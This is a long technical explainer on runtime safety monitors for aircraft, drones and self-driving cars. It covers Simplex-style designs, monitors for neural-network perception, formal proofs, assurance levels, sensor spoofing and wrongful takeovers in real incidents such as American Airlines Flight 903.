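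An aircraft that is banked at 89° and still rolling outwards at 40° per second meets this requirement but will pass 90° whatever the pilot does, so it is outside the recoverable region. The size of the region depends on how quickly the pilot reacts. If the pilot leaves the controls neutral for t seconds after the takeover and then applies full correction, an aircraft rolling outwards reaches a maximum bank angle of

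φ + p/2 − 22.5 ln(1 + p·e^(−2t)/45).

The monitor has to take over while the roll can still be stopped before the bank angle reaches 90°. At a roll rate of 40° per second, a pilot who reacts instantly can still recover from a bank of about 84°. With a reaction time of half a second, the latest safe takeover is at about 76°. If the pilot does nothing, damping alone has to stop the roll, and the monitor must act by 70°. A monitor designed for an unresponsive pilot will therefore sometimes disconnect an autopilot that was about to stop the roll itself.

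This check is short but not obviously simpler than the autopilot. A basic wing leveller can multiply the bank angle and the roll rate each by a constant and add the results, whereas the formula above needs a logarithm. Most of the saving would therefore have to come from using one certified monitor for many autopilots. The example also assumes that rolling does not affect the aircraft's other movements. Skoog and Hook think a realistic model would probably have no exact formula, so designers would need numerical methods like those in the previous section.

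In the same report, the Adaptive Aerospace Group proposed simple limits for a light aircraft, the Cessna R182. For example, the monitor would disconnect the autopilot if the bank angle exceeded 30° or if the aircraft was less than five seconds from breaking a speed limit. Even these limits require information that the monitor may not have. The proposed maximum speed is 160 knots with the flaps and landing gear up, but only 90 knots with the flaps extended to 20° or more, and light aircraft do not generally have a sensor that reports the flap position. Without it, the monitor cannot determine whether an aircraft flying at 120 knots is within its limits. The group suggested two versions of the monitor, one for aircraft that report their flap position and one for those that do not.

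The Cessna also illustrates a better reason than cost for monitoring a simple controller, which is that its specification can be incomplete. The aircraft's existing autopilot was certified and predictable, but it did not measure airspeed. If the pilot selected a climb without enough engine power, the autopilot would try to hold the climb rate even as the aircraft slowed towards a stall. Certification had shown that the autopilot did what its designers specified, but the specification left out airspeed. A monitor that checked airspeed against a minimum would detect the problem.

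The extra parts also cause problems. In early trials on a small drone, researchers deliberately gave the autopilot unreliable position data. A monitor compared each position with the previous one and handed control to the human pilot several times per flight. These handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The trials showed that the switching worked, but they did not test whether a monitor would make certification cheaper.

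### A complex controller with a simple limit

A monitor is most useful when engineers have little hope of proving the controller safe, but the monitor only has to check a few quantities that ordinary instruments measure. The check does not become harder as the controller grows. For example, a geofence monitor checks a drone's position and speed in the same way whether the neural network flying it has a thousand parameters or a billion.

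Many of the designs proposed for aviation fit this description. The worked examples in the current edition of ASTM's F3269 (2021) include the learned autopilot described earlier and a neural network that adapts an aircraft's flight control. Between 2015 and 2017, NASA extended its work on ground collision avoidance to small drones, adding a geofence and an automatic forced landing. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA and the FAA, considers a highly automated system that controls the flight and propulsion of an electric aircraft with vertical take-off.

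The limits are easy to check in flight because people did the difficult work beforehand. Surveyors mapped the terrain, test pilots measured the stall speed, and someone marked on a map where the drone was allowed to go. The monitor only has to compare the aircraft's predicted path with these limits.

Checking a vehicle against a fixed limit works as long as the hazard stays where it was. A terrain map made last year does not include a crane that went up last week. A geofence around a park doesn't show whether there is a crowd inside, so a drone could obey it and still land on someone. The monitor covers only the hazard the limit describes, and for many vehicles the most serious hazards are people and other vehicles, which move.

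### A simple controller whose safety is hard to judge

A routine that makes a drone descend vertically and switch off its motors is easy to write and fairly easy to verify, but whether it is safe to use depends on what is below the drone. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a delivery drone whose vision system fails over a city. If it lands immediately, it may come down in trees or on a busy road.

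Many fallbacks belong in this category, because designers choose fallbacks that are simple enough to verify. Braking to a standstill is a good response in a car park but a dangerous one on a level crossing. The designer therefore has to prove that the fallback carries out its manoeuvre correctly and also ensure that the manoeuvre is safe where the vehicle will perform it.

Sinha and colleagues choose suitable landing areas in advance and restrict how the drone flies so that it can always reach one. The monitor then doesn't have to judge the ground below at the last moment. They developed this approach for controllers that depend on learned perception, which are the hardest to monitor.

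### A complex controller whose safety is hard to judge

A self-driving car uses neural networks to turn camera images and other sensor data into a list of the objects around it. To check that the networks have not missed a pedestrian, a monitor would have to detect pedestrians itself, which is the task the networks were built for. A simple monitor will probably be worse at this than the networks, so it will miss some pedestrians and raise false alarms. A monitor that performs as well as the networks will probably be another neural network, and just as hard to verify.

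Altitude is easier to monitor than pedestrian detection because an altimeter measures height directly, while no instrument measures whether a shape is a pedestrian. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, including checking a narrower requirement.

### Checking only that something is there

To avoid a collision, a car often only needs to detect that something solid is in the way, whether it is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a fridge that has fallen off a lorry. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor built around this narrower requirement. The monitor detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups nearby points into objects. If it finds a dangerous obstacle that the neural network missed, it brings the car to a full stop.

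Unlike a neural network, the algorithm has a known detection limit. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, summarise it in one inequality. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings of the algorithm. An obstacle has to be taller to be detectable further away.

This gives the car a maximum safe speed. Suppose that k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 m (values invented for illustration). The monitor is then certain to detect an obstacle 1 m tall from 40 m away, but one 0.5 m tall only from 15 m. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop within 40 m from a speed of about 19 m/s, or 68 km/h. To stop within 15 m, it can drive at no more than about 11 m/s, or 41 km/h. The designer has to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover, and covering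 smaller ones may slow the whole journey.

The narrower requirement makes the monitor verifiable but leaves out much of what a driver needs. For example, the guarantee does not cover traffic lights or a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road. The monitor may also stop the car unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that this caution can substantially reduce performance even when the neural network is working properly.

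Part of the difficulty may be that safety standards forbid the monitor to use unverified output from the network, including the position of the lane markings. Without this information, it may be hard to distinguish a car parked beside a bend from one blocking the road. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes relaxing this rule under strict conditions.

### Making the controller supply the evidence

Daniel Jackson and colleagues kept the broader requirement but gave most of the work to the controller. In their design, *Certified Control* (2021), the controller must assemble evidence, called a certificate, that its next action is safe. The monitor checks the certificate and does no perception of its own, so it can be small enough for engineers to verify formally.

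Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Sha's sorting example and Black-Box Simplex both rely on this, and certified control applies it to evidence about the surroundings.

In a simplified example, a controller plans to keep driving because the lane is clear for the next 30 m. It selects lidar readings that came from the road surface and submits them as its certificate. The monitor checks that the readings cover the lane and that the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle. At 30 m, a scanner that takes a reading every 0.2° produces points about 10 cm apart sideways, too close together for a pedestrian to stand between them. The monitor only has to measure the gaps, which requires some geometry but doesn't require recognising a pedestrian. The controller can use any algorithm to choose the readings, including a neural network.

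The sensor readings have to be genuine, or a faulty controller could use false ones to justify any action. Jackson and colleagues therefore count the sensor hardware among the parts that must be trustworthy, along with the monitor and the low-level controls. They demonstrated the approach with a certificate for lidar data and verified it formally.

The design's weakness is that the monitor can override a controller that is acting safely but can't prove it. For example, a wet road can reflect laser pulses away from the scanner, leaving gaps in the readings. The monitor would then have to reject the certificate, even if the lane was clear and the controller had correctly determined this from its cameras. Because the monitor takes over when evidence is missing, the design's permissiveness depends on how often a sound controller can find a certificate.

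Some judgements may have no suitable certificate. Lidar readings can show that the lane is empty now, but it is hard to imagine a short piece of evidence showing that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait. The monitor could require the car to drive slowly enough to stop if the pedestrian steps out, but this replaces the difficult judgement with a cautious assumption.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

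Neural networks often fail on inputs that differ from their training data. Sinha and colleagues trained a network on images from clear mornings to estimate a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line. In 20 simulated runs, it began to rain after 20 seconds, the estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. A monitor could therefore watch for unfamiliar inputs without checking the network's answers.

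Once a monitor detects the failure, the aircraft still has to reach safety without the information that the network used to provide. Sinha and colleagues use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Their controller makes two plans in every cycle. The first continues the task using the network's estimates. The second uses only measurements that would still be reliable if the network failed, and leads to a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain without those estimates. For the drone, this might mean being stationary on the ground in a suitable landing area.

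Both plans must begin with the same command, so that the vehicle can follow the rest of the second plan if an alarm occurs in the next cycle, much as in Black-Box Simplex. If no such pair of plans exists for a command, the controller has to choose a different command.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land, until it found a plan that would take it safely across even if its vision failed on the way. Another drone, which looked for a fallback plan only after its vision failed, came down on the road. Both results assume a monitor that detects the failure perfectly.

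Sinha and colleagues replace this perfect monitor with a real one that uses an anomaly score, a number that indicates how unfamiliar an input is. They run trials in the new conditions and record the score each time the network's error first exceeds a chosen limit. They then use a method called conformal prediction to set the threshold so that most of the recorded failures would have triggered the alarm. With 100 recorded failures and a 5% tolerance for missed ones, the threshold is roughly the sixth-lowest score, and any higher score triggers the fallback.

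The probability that the vehicle stays safe for a whole run is then at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D,

where δ is the tolerance for missed failures and N is the number of recorded failures. The term D measures how much the conditions at failure differ between the trials and real use. It is zero if the environment stays the same and the trials use the same controller with a perfect monitor, but otherwise there is no tight bound on it without further assumptions.

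The formula also shows how much data the method needs. To keep the overall risk below 5%, the designer needs at least 20 recorded failures, and for a risk of 1% at least 100. This is manageable, and far less data than retraining the network would take. But a risk of one in a million would require a million recorded failures, and commercial aviation requires a still lower risk for its worst accidents. Someone also has to anticipate the new conditions to run trials in them. A designer who expects rain can calibrate for it, but the guarantee does not cover failures of a kind nobody anticipated.

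The guarantee holds however poor the anomaly score is, but a poor score leads to more false alarms. If the scores for good and bad estimates overlap heavily, a threshold that catches 95% of the failures will also interrupt many runs in which the network was working. Sinha and colleagues report few false alarms in their taxiing simulations, but no theorem limits the number in other settings.

Setting the limit on the network's error is another compromise. A generous limit means the controller must leave wide margins for error even in normal operation, while a strict one makes the monitor trigger the fallback more readily.

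### Judging danger from partial information

An anomaly score measures how unusual an input looks, which is only indirectly related to danger. A separate line of research, from both before and after the work on Fallback-Safe MPC, tries to estimate the probability of danger itself from all sensor readings so far.

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle is moving near the runway. The aircraft's sensors report the vehicle's position with some error, so the monitor cannot observe the true state. It has to work out which states are consistent with the readings, how probable each one is and how dangerous it would be. The risk of a sequence of readings τ is the average

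R(τ) = Σ P(s | τ) · r(s),

where P(s | τ) is the probability of being in state s after those readings, and r(s) is the danger in that state.

The vehicle's driver may also make choices that nobody can assign a probability to. The monitor then has to assume the choices that give the highest risk. Junges and colleagues show that tracking all the possibilities can require exponentially growing memory. They also give another method whose computing time grows much more slowly.

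*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives a simpler example. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states with known probabilities, while an observer receives only readings that depend on the state. In the example, a car is on a dry road, on an icy road or off the road. The sensor recognises a dry road, but reports "icy" both on ice and off the road.

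Suppose the sensor reports dry, icy, icy. According to the model, 55% of all runs begin with these readings. That 55% consists of 32.5% in which the car is off the road and 22.5% in which it is still on the ice. The risk is therefore 32.5/55, or about 59%. After only the first two readings, the risk is 10%.

Van der Maas and Junges define two kinds of error in terms of these risks. A missed alarm occurs when the risk of a sequence of readings is above a chosen threshold but the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. A false alarm occurs when the risk is below the threshold but the monitor raises one. The definitions also allow two thresholds, with no verdict required for risks between them. A correct monitor makes neither error. With a threshold of 25%, a monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for sequences of up to three readings.

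Even this correct monitor will often be wrong about whether the car has left the road. The car is still on the road in about 41% of cases when the monitor raises an alarm after "dry, icy, icy", and has already left it in 10% of cases when the monitor raises no alarm after "dry, icy". Neither counts as an error under the formal definitions, because the monitor's output is correct given its readings. But a takeover is wrongful in the sense used here if an alarm triggers it while the car is still on the road and the controller would have kept it there.

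Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. With a threshold of 5%, the monitor would raise an alarm after the first icy reading, when the car is still on the road nine times out of ten. Reducing both requires a better sensor, such as one that can distinguish ice from grass.

It is also hard to prove that a monitor is correct, even in the formal sense. The number of possible sequences of readings grows exponentially with their length. With two possible readings per step, there are about a trillion sequences of 40 steps. Van der Maas and Junges prove that the problem is coNP-hard, so probably no method solves every case quickly. Their software can still handle some large cases, and has produced monitors that are provably correct for 10²² sequences. Because the difficult work happens in advance, as with the terrain map, the finished monitor can be a small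 table of rules that needs no probability calculations on board.

All of this assumes the designer knows the model, including every probability in it. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead learn the probabilities from simulated runs. They represent each probability as a range that narrows as more data comes in. The monitor calculates the risk for the most dangerous combination of values within these ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than the best possible estimate from the same readings. That best estimate can still be wrong about the actual situation, for the same reason as in the icy-road example.

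Skurka and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary hidden Markov model, which uses a single learned value for each probability. In a test with two robots that had to avoid colliding, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the version with ranges almost always overestimated it. In most of the tests, this overestimation led to only slightly more false alarms than the ideal monitor raised. But the ranges stay wide for situations that rarely occur in the data, so the monitor will tend to overestimate risk most in those situations, perhaps considerably, whether or not they are dangerous.

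The method also requires the designer to know which states the system can be in. When Skurka and colleagues left some relevant variables out of a test based on snakes and ladders, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. In their largest simulations, which modelled an aircraft landing and had more than 10,000 states, every monitor they trained produced estimates far from the ideal ones. They suspect that the learning stopped too early and that collisions were too rare.

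## When can a monitor be trusted?

Skurka and colleagues could measure how far their monitors fell short because they had an ideal monitor for comparison. The designer of a monitor for a real aircraft or car has no such reference, and serious accidents are too rare to count in tests. The case for trusting the monitor therefore depends largely on six conditions that the designer can check separately. A monitor that meets only five of them can still fail.

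| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The specification describes the real danger | The monitor keeps a drone inside its boundary on the map while the drone descends into the ground |
| The monitor acts early enough | It detects the danger when the fallback can no longer prevent the accident |
| The code matches the specification | A reversed sign makes the monitor ignore real danger, or take over when there is none |
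| The monitor fails independently of the controller | Dirt covers the one camera that both of them use, and both miss the same obstacle |
| The inputs are genuine | A false position report makes a straying aircraft appear to be on course, or the reverse |
| The evidence still applies to the current controller | Retraining changes the kinds of hazard that arise, and the monitor misses more of the new ones |

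### What a formal proof covers

A mathematical proof can show that a monitor acts early enough, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center developed a general proof for Simplex designs and in 2024 applied it to drones, also called unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues) uses a theorem prover, which is software that accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from the earlier ones.

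Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition that each check must find true for the controller to stay in command, and τ the longest time between two checks. The designer also chooses a condition G, which describes the recoverable region or a part of it. According to the verified theorem, S always holds if three statements are true:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. If S is true and a check has just found M true, S stays true under the controller until the next check. If M has become false by then, G is true.
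3. If the fallback takes over when G is true, S stays true for as long as the fallback runs.

The designer still has to prove these statements for the machine in question. In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, an aircraft with an unverified flight planner has to stay inside a circular airspace. The planner is in command in an inner circle. Around it is a warning ring, where the fallback turns the aircraft until it points at the centre and then flies straight there. The ring is wide enough if its width is at least

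τ√(Vx² + Vy²) + 2r,

where Vx and Vy are the highest speeds the aircraft can reach in the two map directions and r is its largest turning radius. The first term is the distance the aircraft might fly between two checks, and the second is room for the turn.

Suppose that both speed limits are 20 m/s, the monitor checks every half second, and the fallback turns the aircraft by 0.5 radians (about 29°) per second. The aircraft could then fly 14 m before the monitor detects that it has left the inner circle. Its turning radius could be 57 m, so the ring has to be about 127 m wide. If the monitor checked only every two seconds, the formula would give a width of about 170 m, and an aircraft with a 127 m ring could leave its airspace before the fallback turned it round.

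Attempting a proof can also uncover requirements that nobody had written down. In another example, one drone follows another and must not get too close. The proof worked only after Slagel and colleagues limited τ, the time between checks, to at most the time the following drone needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

The circular-airspace example ignores height, so the theorem would still hold for an aircraft that flew into the ground inside the circle. A theorem prover can check that a system meets S, but people have to judge whether S includes everything that matters. The planner can choose any path, but the proof also depends on the speed limits Vx and Vy. If a strong tailwind pushes the aircraft past those limits, the ring may be too narrow.

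The proof also assumes that the monitor knows the aircraft's true position at every check. The proof covers a mathematical description of the monitor, so it applies to the aircraft only if the code written or generated from that description matches it. Slagel and colleagues deliberately leave aside the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

### From specification to code

One way to avoid programming mistakes is to generate the monitor's code automatically. NASA has developed a chain of tools for this. An engineer writes a requirement in a restricted form of English, such as "when the height is below 100 metres, the airspeed shall always be above 40 metres per second". A tool called FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A second tool, Copilot, then produces a monitor in the programming language C.

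Generating the monitor's code from the written requirement keeps a programmer from misreading it, but any mistake in the requirement will also be in the code. If the requirement sets a minimum speed of 40 m/s and that is too slow for safe flight, the monitor will still enforce it. The code also checks only what is written in the requirement, so the engineer has to set the minimum speed high enough to leave time for the recovery.

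When people write the checks by hand, the results can vary widely. Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, hired 24 graduate students from two universities to write self-checks for an aerospace program. A self-check is code that tests for errors while the program runs, so it resembles a small monitor inside the program. Each student first wrote checks from the requirements alone, then studied an existing version of the program and added checks based on its code.

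The self-checks revealed faults that an earlier test had missed, even though that test had compared the outputs of 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs. This is probably because a self-check can examine a program's intermediate results, while a comparison between versions covers only their final answers. On 100,000 new inputs, the self-checks and comparisons between pairs of versions found the same number of faults, but not the same ones.

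Some students wrote much more effective checks than others. Some checks missed errors they could have caught because the student had put them in the wrong place. Many checks reported errors that did not exist, and each false report came from a new fault that the checks had introduced. In a monitored vehicle, such a fault could cause a wrongful takeover even with perfect sensors and a sensible safety margin.

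Checks based on the requirements alone were generally less effective than a combination of those checks and ones based on reading the program. That combination is hard to achieve when monitoring a neural network. The students could read the program and work out what its intermediate results should be, but a network's internal numbers can't be interpreted that way. A monitor that doesn't use the controller's internals is easier to keep when the controller changes, but it lacks the information that made some of the students' checks effective.

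### Assurance levels

Aviation regulators cannot inspect every line of code, so they require more rigorous development where an error would do more harm. Development assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Tests of Level A software, for instance, must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

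A level therefore measures effort and does not convert directly into a failure rate. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* similarly criticizes the industry's assurance "objectives" as essentially a list of activities whose intended result is undefined.

F3269 sets no minimum level for the controller, as long as the parts around it meet the level its function requires. Earlier guidance was stricter. ARP4754, SAE International's 1996 guideline for developing aircraft systems, allowed a Level A function to consist of a Level C channel, which does the work, and a Level A monitor. The 2010 revision, ARP4754A, made the rule more general. If a catastrophe required errors in two independent parts, the developer could build one to Level A and the other to at least Level C, or both to Level B. SAE replaced this revision with ARP4754B in December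 2023, so developers using the rule now should take its terms from that version.

Developing the working channel to Level C gives some confidence that it will seldom need the monitor. Under F3269, that confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as flight tests. It is needed because the total risk depends on both how often the controller creates danger and how often the monitor misses it.

The NASA report applied the idea to a hypothetical electric air taxi. A highly automated landing program would have a low assurance level, while the monitor and a less automated control mode would have a high one. The operator could introduce the aircraft with expert pilots, who could manage the less automated mode after a takeover, and let the landing program mature in service. The report concluded that this split could give equivalent safety.

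But the air taxi's fallback includes the pilot. The company planned to move gradually to pilots with minimal training. If it did so while the monitor still handed control to the less automated mode, the safety argument would fail even if the software stayed the same.

### Independence from the controller

Suppose a controller creates a hazard once in a thousand flights and its monitor fails one time in a thousand. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in a million flights. But if the situations that make the controller fail also make the monitor fail, accidents could be almost as frequent as hazards.

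Separate development teams do not guarantee independent failures. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programmers independently write versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

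A monitor usually performs a different and simpler task than the controller, which probably makes identical mistakes less likely than in this experiment. But some designs lose part of that advantage. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it supervises and predicts how risky the component's output is. Such a monitor can learn the conditions in which the component tends to be wrong. However, if a dirty lens hides a pedestrian, neither the monitor nor the component has any data about the pedestrian.

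Separate sensors can prevent a lens problem from affecting both the monitor and the controller, but they may not protect against bad weather, since thick fog affects both cameras and lidar. The monitor and the controller may also share a processor or a power supply. A controller that uses up the shared processor's time can delay the check meant to stop it. ARP4754A allows a lower assurance level for the second part only if developers have shown that the parts are independent.

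### Measurements that someone may have falsified

The input manager described earlier can detect many broken sensors because their readings contradict the others. An attacker can avoid detection by choosing false readings that are consistent with each other. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, preprint, October 2026) analyses when a monitor can still apply its switching rule. It considers a mobile phone network where a learned controller shares the load between cells, partly using measurements from customers' phones.

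A simpler example is an aircraft that must stay above 200 m when an attacker may have falsified one of its altimeters. If it has two altimeters, and they read 100 m and 500 m, the monitor cannot tell which is right. With three, at least two are correct and agree, so the monitor can use their reading. If the attacker can falsify two altimeters, the aircraft needs five, because with four the two falsified ones could agree with each other against the two correct ones.

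If an attacker may control any q of the measurements, the monitor must be able to work out the machine's state after discarding any 2q of them. Control theorists call this property 2q-sparse observability. The measurements can be of different quantities, because the monitor can work out one quantity from another using a model of the machine and a series of past readings.

Al-Eryani proves that, when the measurements contain no noise, this condition decides whether a monitor can guarantee safety while intervening only after the state has really crossed the trigger threshold. If the condition fails, a safe and an unsafe course of events can produce exactly the same readings. More computing power or training data would not help, since the readings contain nothing that distinguishes the two. (The proof assumes that the controller is able to bring about the unsafe course of events. In some of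 the networks tested, it was not.)

A more cautious monitor can stay safe even then. It considers every state consistent with the readings and takes over if any of them is beyond the threshold. If the altimeters read 100 m and 500 m, it takes over, which is right if the aircraft is at 100 m but wrongful if it is at 500 m. This caution protects the aircraft from a missed hazard, but it also lets the attacker switch off a working controller by falsifying one instrument.

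Random noise in the measurements adds to the problem. Let v be the largest amount of noise expected over the monitor's observation period. The controller may work undisturbed while the safety-relevant quantity is at or below τ₀, and the monitor takes over when any possible value exceeds τ₁. Al-Eryani shows that the cautious monitor can avoid interrupting the controller below τ₀ exactly when

γ ≥ 2v/(τ₁ − τ₀).

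Here γ measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant quantity shows up in the remaining measurements after the designer removes the 2q whose loss would hide it most. In a simulated network with γ = 0.913, τ₀ = 0.20 and τ₁ = 0.30, the condition holds at a noise level of 0.03, which requires γ to be at least 0.6, but fails at 0.1, which requires at least 2.0. When it fails, the designer needs quieter or better-placed sensors, or a wider gap between the controller's normal range and the trigger.

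A monitor can sometimes tolerate more falsified measurements if it has to determine less about the system. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurements, a monitor that had to determine the load in every cell could tolerate one falsified measurement, while one that needed only the total load could tolerate three. However, narrowing the task to a safety condition covering three of the cells brought no improvement.

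Trusted measurements can make a larger difference. Six of the measurements in the ring came from phones. The others came from counters inside the base stations, and the attacker could not falsify these. With two counters, the network could still tolerate only one false measurement, but with three, all six phone measurements could be false because the counters alone were enough to work out the state. An aircraft designer could apply the same test by asking whether the instruments on board would be enough if every outside radio signal were false.

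Designers can overestimate how many false measurements a system can tolerate. A model fitted to data from the six-cell network gave a limit of three when the correct limit was one, even though the model's error was only about 0.14%. The yes-or-no test for observability counts a quantity as measurable even if its effect on the readings is too small to detect. Comparing γ with a minimum value avoids this mistake.

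The underlying condition comes from established work on estimating a system's state under attack, but the figures for the six-cell ring come from a single author's small, simplified model and will differ for other networks. The analysis also assumes that the attacker cannot switch to a different set of measurements during the attack.

### When the controller changes

The Simplex proof still holds after engineers retrain the controller, but the monitor's success rate may no longer match the one measured in tests, because the controller determines which hazards the monitor has to deal with.

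Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested a safety monitor in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive a car and saved it at five successive stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. Its conventional software estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from lidar data, which the network did not use, and braked if the car came too close to one.

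Each version of the network drove in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded drives with the monitor, but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the hazard from arising, so the comparison would no longer have involved the same crash.

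The table compares the second version with the fifth and last. Without the monitor, these were the two safest.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor (2nd → 5th version) | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
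| Twice of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the last version of the controller was safer than the second, but with the monitor it was more dangerous, in all four kinds of traffic. With twice the vehicles, the second version would have crashed about 690 times in 1,000 km without the monitor. The monitor prevented about 520 of these crashes, leaving 170. The last version would have crashed 510 times, but the monitor prevented only about 310 of these crashes, leaving 200.

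The number of crashes that still happened with the monitor on rose, so the last version must have caused more crashes that the monitor could not prevent. If training had only removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, the monitor's success rate would have fallen but the number of remaining crashes would have stayed the same.

An engineer who measured the monitor's success rate with the second version of the controller and assumed it still applied to the last version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. That is 39% lower than the simulated rate of 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which is much more work than testing them separately.

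*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that suit such tests because they apply to a particular pair of model and monitor. "Safety gain" compares the pair with the model alone, and is negative if the monitor makes the system less safe. "Residual hazard" compares the pair with a perfect model. The third measure is how much availability the system loses because of the monitor.

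Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming that it is common. Without the monitor, even the last version of their simulated car crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres, and all five versions came from one training process. A mature controller might not show the same effect, but a developer would have to test it to find out.

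The experiment also left out the harm that the monitor itself could do. Alerts more than two seconds before a crash had no effect on the car, but on the road each of them could have made it brake hard. With twice the vehicles, the monitor raised such an alert in about 0.8% of the simulation steps for the last version. At ten steps per second, that averages one alert every 12 or 13 seconds of driving, although the alerts may have come in bursts and some may have been early warnings of a real crash.

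## How does a monitor come to switch off a sound controller?

An engineer who wants fewer wrongful takeovers first has to find the source of the error, because a better sensor does not help if the limit is badly chosen. The error can come from five places.

| Where the error enters | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The reading is false, and the monitor applies its rule correctly to it | Space Shuttle mission STS-51-F, Qantas Flight 72 |
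| Monitored property | The reading is true, but it is a poor sign of the hazard | American Airlines Flight 903, the ispace Moon landing |
| Threshold | The property is a good sign, but the limit leaves more margin than the situation needs | A car that brakes for a driver who was about to steer |
| The monitor itself | The monitor does not do what its specification requires | Tesla's recall of 2021, possibly Comair Flight 5054 |
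| Timing | Two computers are both right, but about slightly different moments | The paired channels of an Airbus flight control computer |

In several of these cases, the monitor removed an engine, a display or a sensor from service, not a controller. The logic is the same, since a working component was removed because a check flagged it as faulty.

### Real motion that looked like bad data

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, levelled off at 16,000 feet. Both pilots believed the autothrottle was holding 210 knots, but it was not engaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and stalled, meaning its wings lost much of their lift. It rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured.

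During the upset, the main cockpit displays, which show attitude, airspeed and altitude, went blank, leaving the pilots with only the small standby instruments. The captain said they were blank for "2 to 3 seconds". The first officer said it happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

*Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the aviation regulator, explains why the displays disappeared. The computers that draw the displays also check the incoming data. If the roll angle, for example, changes by more than 40° per second, the computer treats the data as possibly corrupt, resets itself and runs a self-test for several seconds. This is usually reasonable, because an aircraft rolling at 40° per second would complete a full roll in nine seconds, which airliners do not do in ordinary service. But the flight recorder showed that this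 aircraft really had rolled faster than that, so the displays were correct when the check removed them.

The NTSB (1997) attributed the upset to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed, and also criticised how they recovered from the stall. The blank displays did not cause the upset, but the wrongful takeover made the recovery more dangerous, although it still succeeded. Airbus told investigators that it knew of no earlier reset during an upset.

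Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the monitor's action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect", because the monitor did exactly what its specification required. (They describe the suspected fault as one in a data bus, the shared wiring that carries signals between computers. The NTSB letter places the check in the display computers, and the argument works either way.)

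A higher threshold would have helped only partly, because the rate of change alone cannot show whether the data is corrupt or the aircraft is really rolling that fast. Corrupt data can jump by a small or large amount, and a real upset can produce roll rates in the same range. With a limit of, say, 100° per second, the displays would have kept working through this upset, but the check would also have let through false jumps of 60° or 80° per second.

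The false alarms also come at the worst time. An airliner rolls at more than 40° per second only when it is out of control, so whenever the check rejects real motion as bad data, the pilots are already in an emergency. The check could therefore be badly designed even if it raised only one false alarm in millions of flight hours.

### The same symptom from a unit that broke its specification

A similar event in March 2001 had a different cause. Comair Flight 5054, a turboprop, ran into ice at 17,000 feet, went out of control and rolled over. Both attitude displays blacked out on the way down. They kept flickering, so the pilots expected them to return soon and did not switch to the backup instrument. The pilots recovered at about 10,000 feet by looking out of the window once the aircraft dropped out of the clouds.

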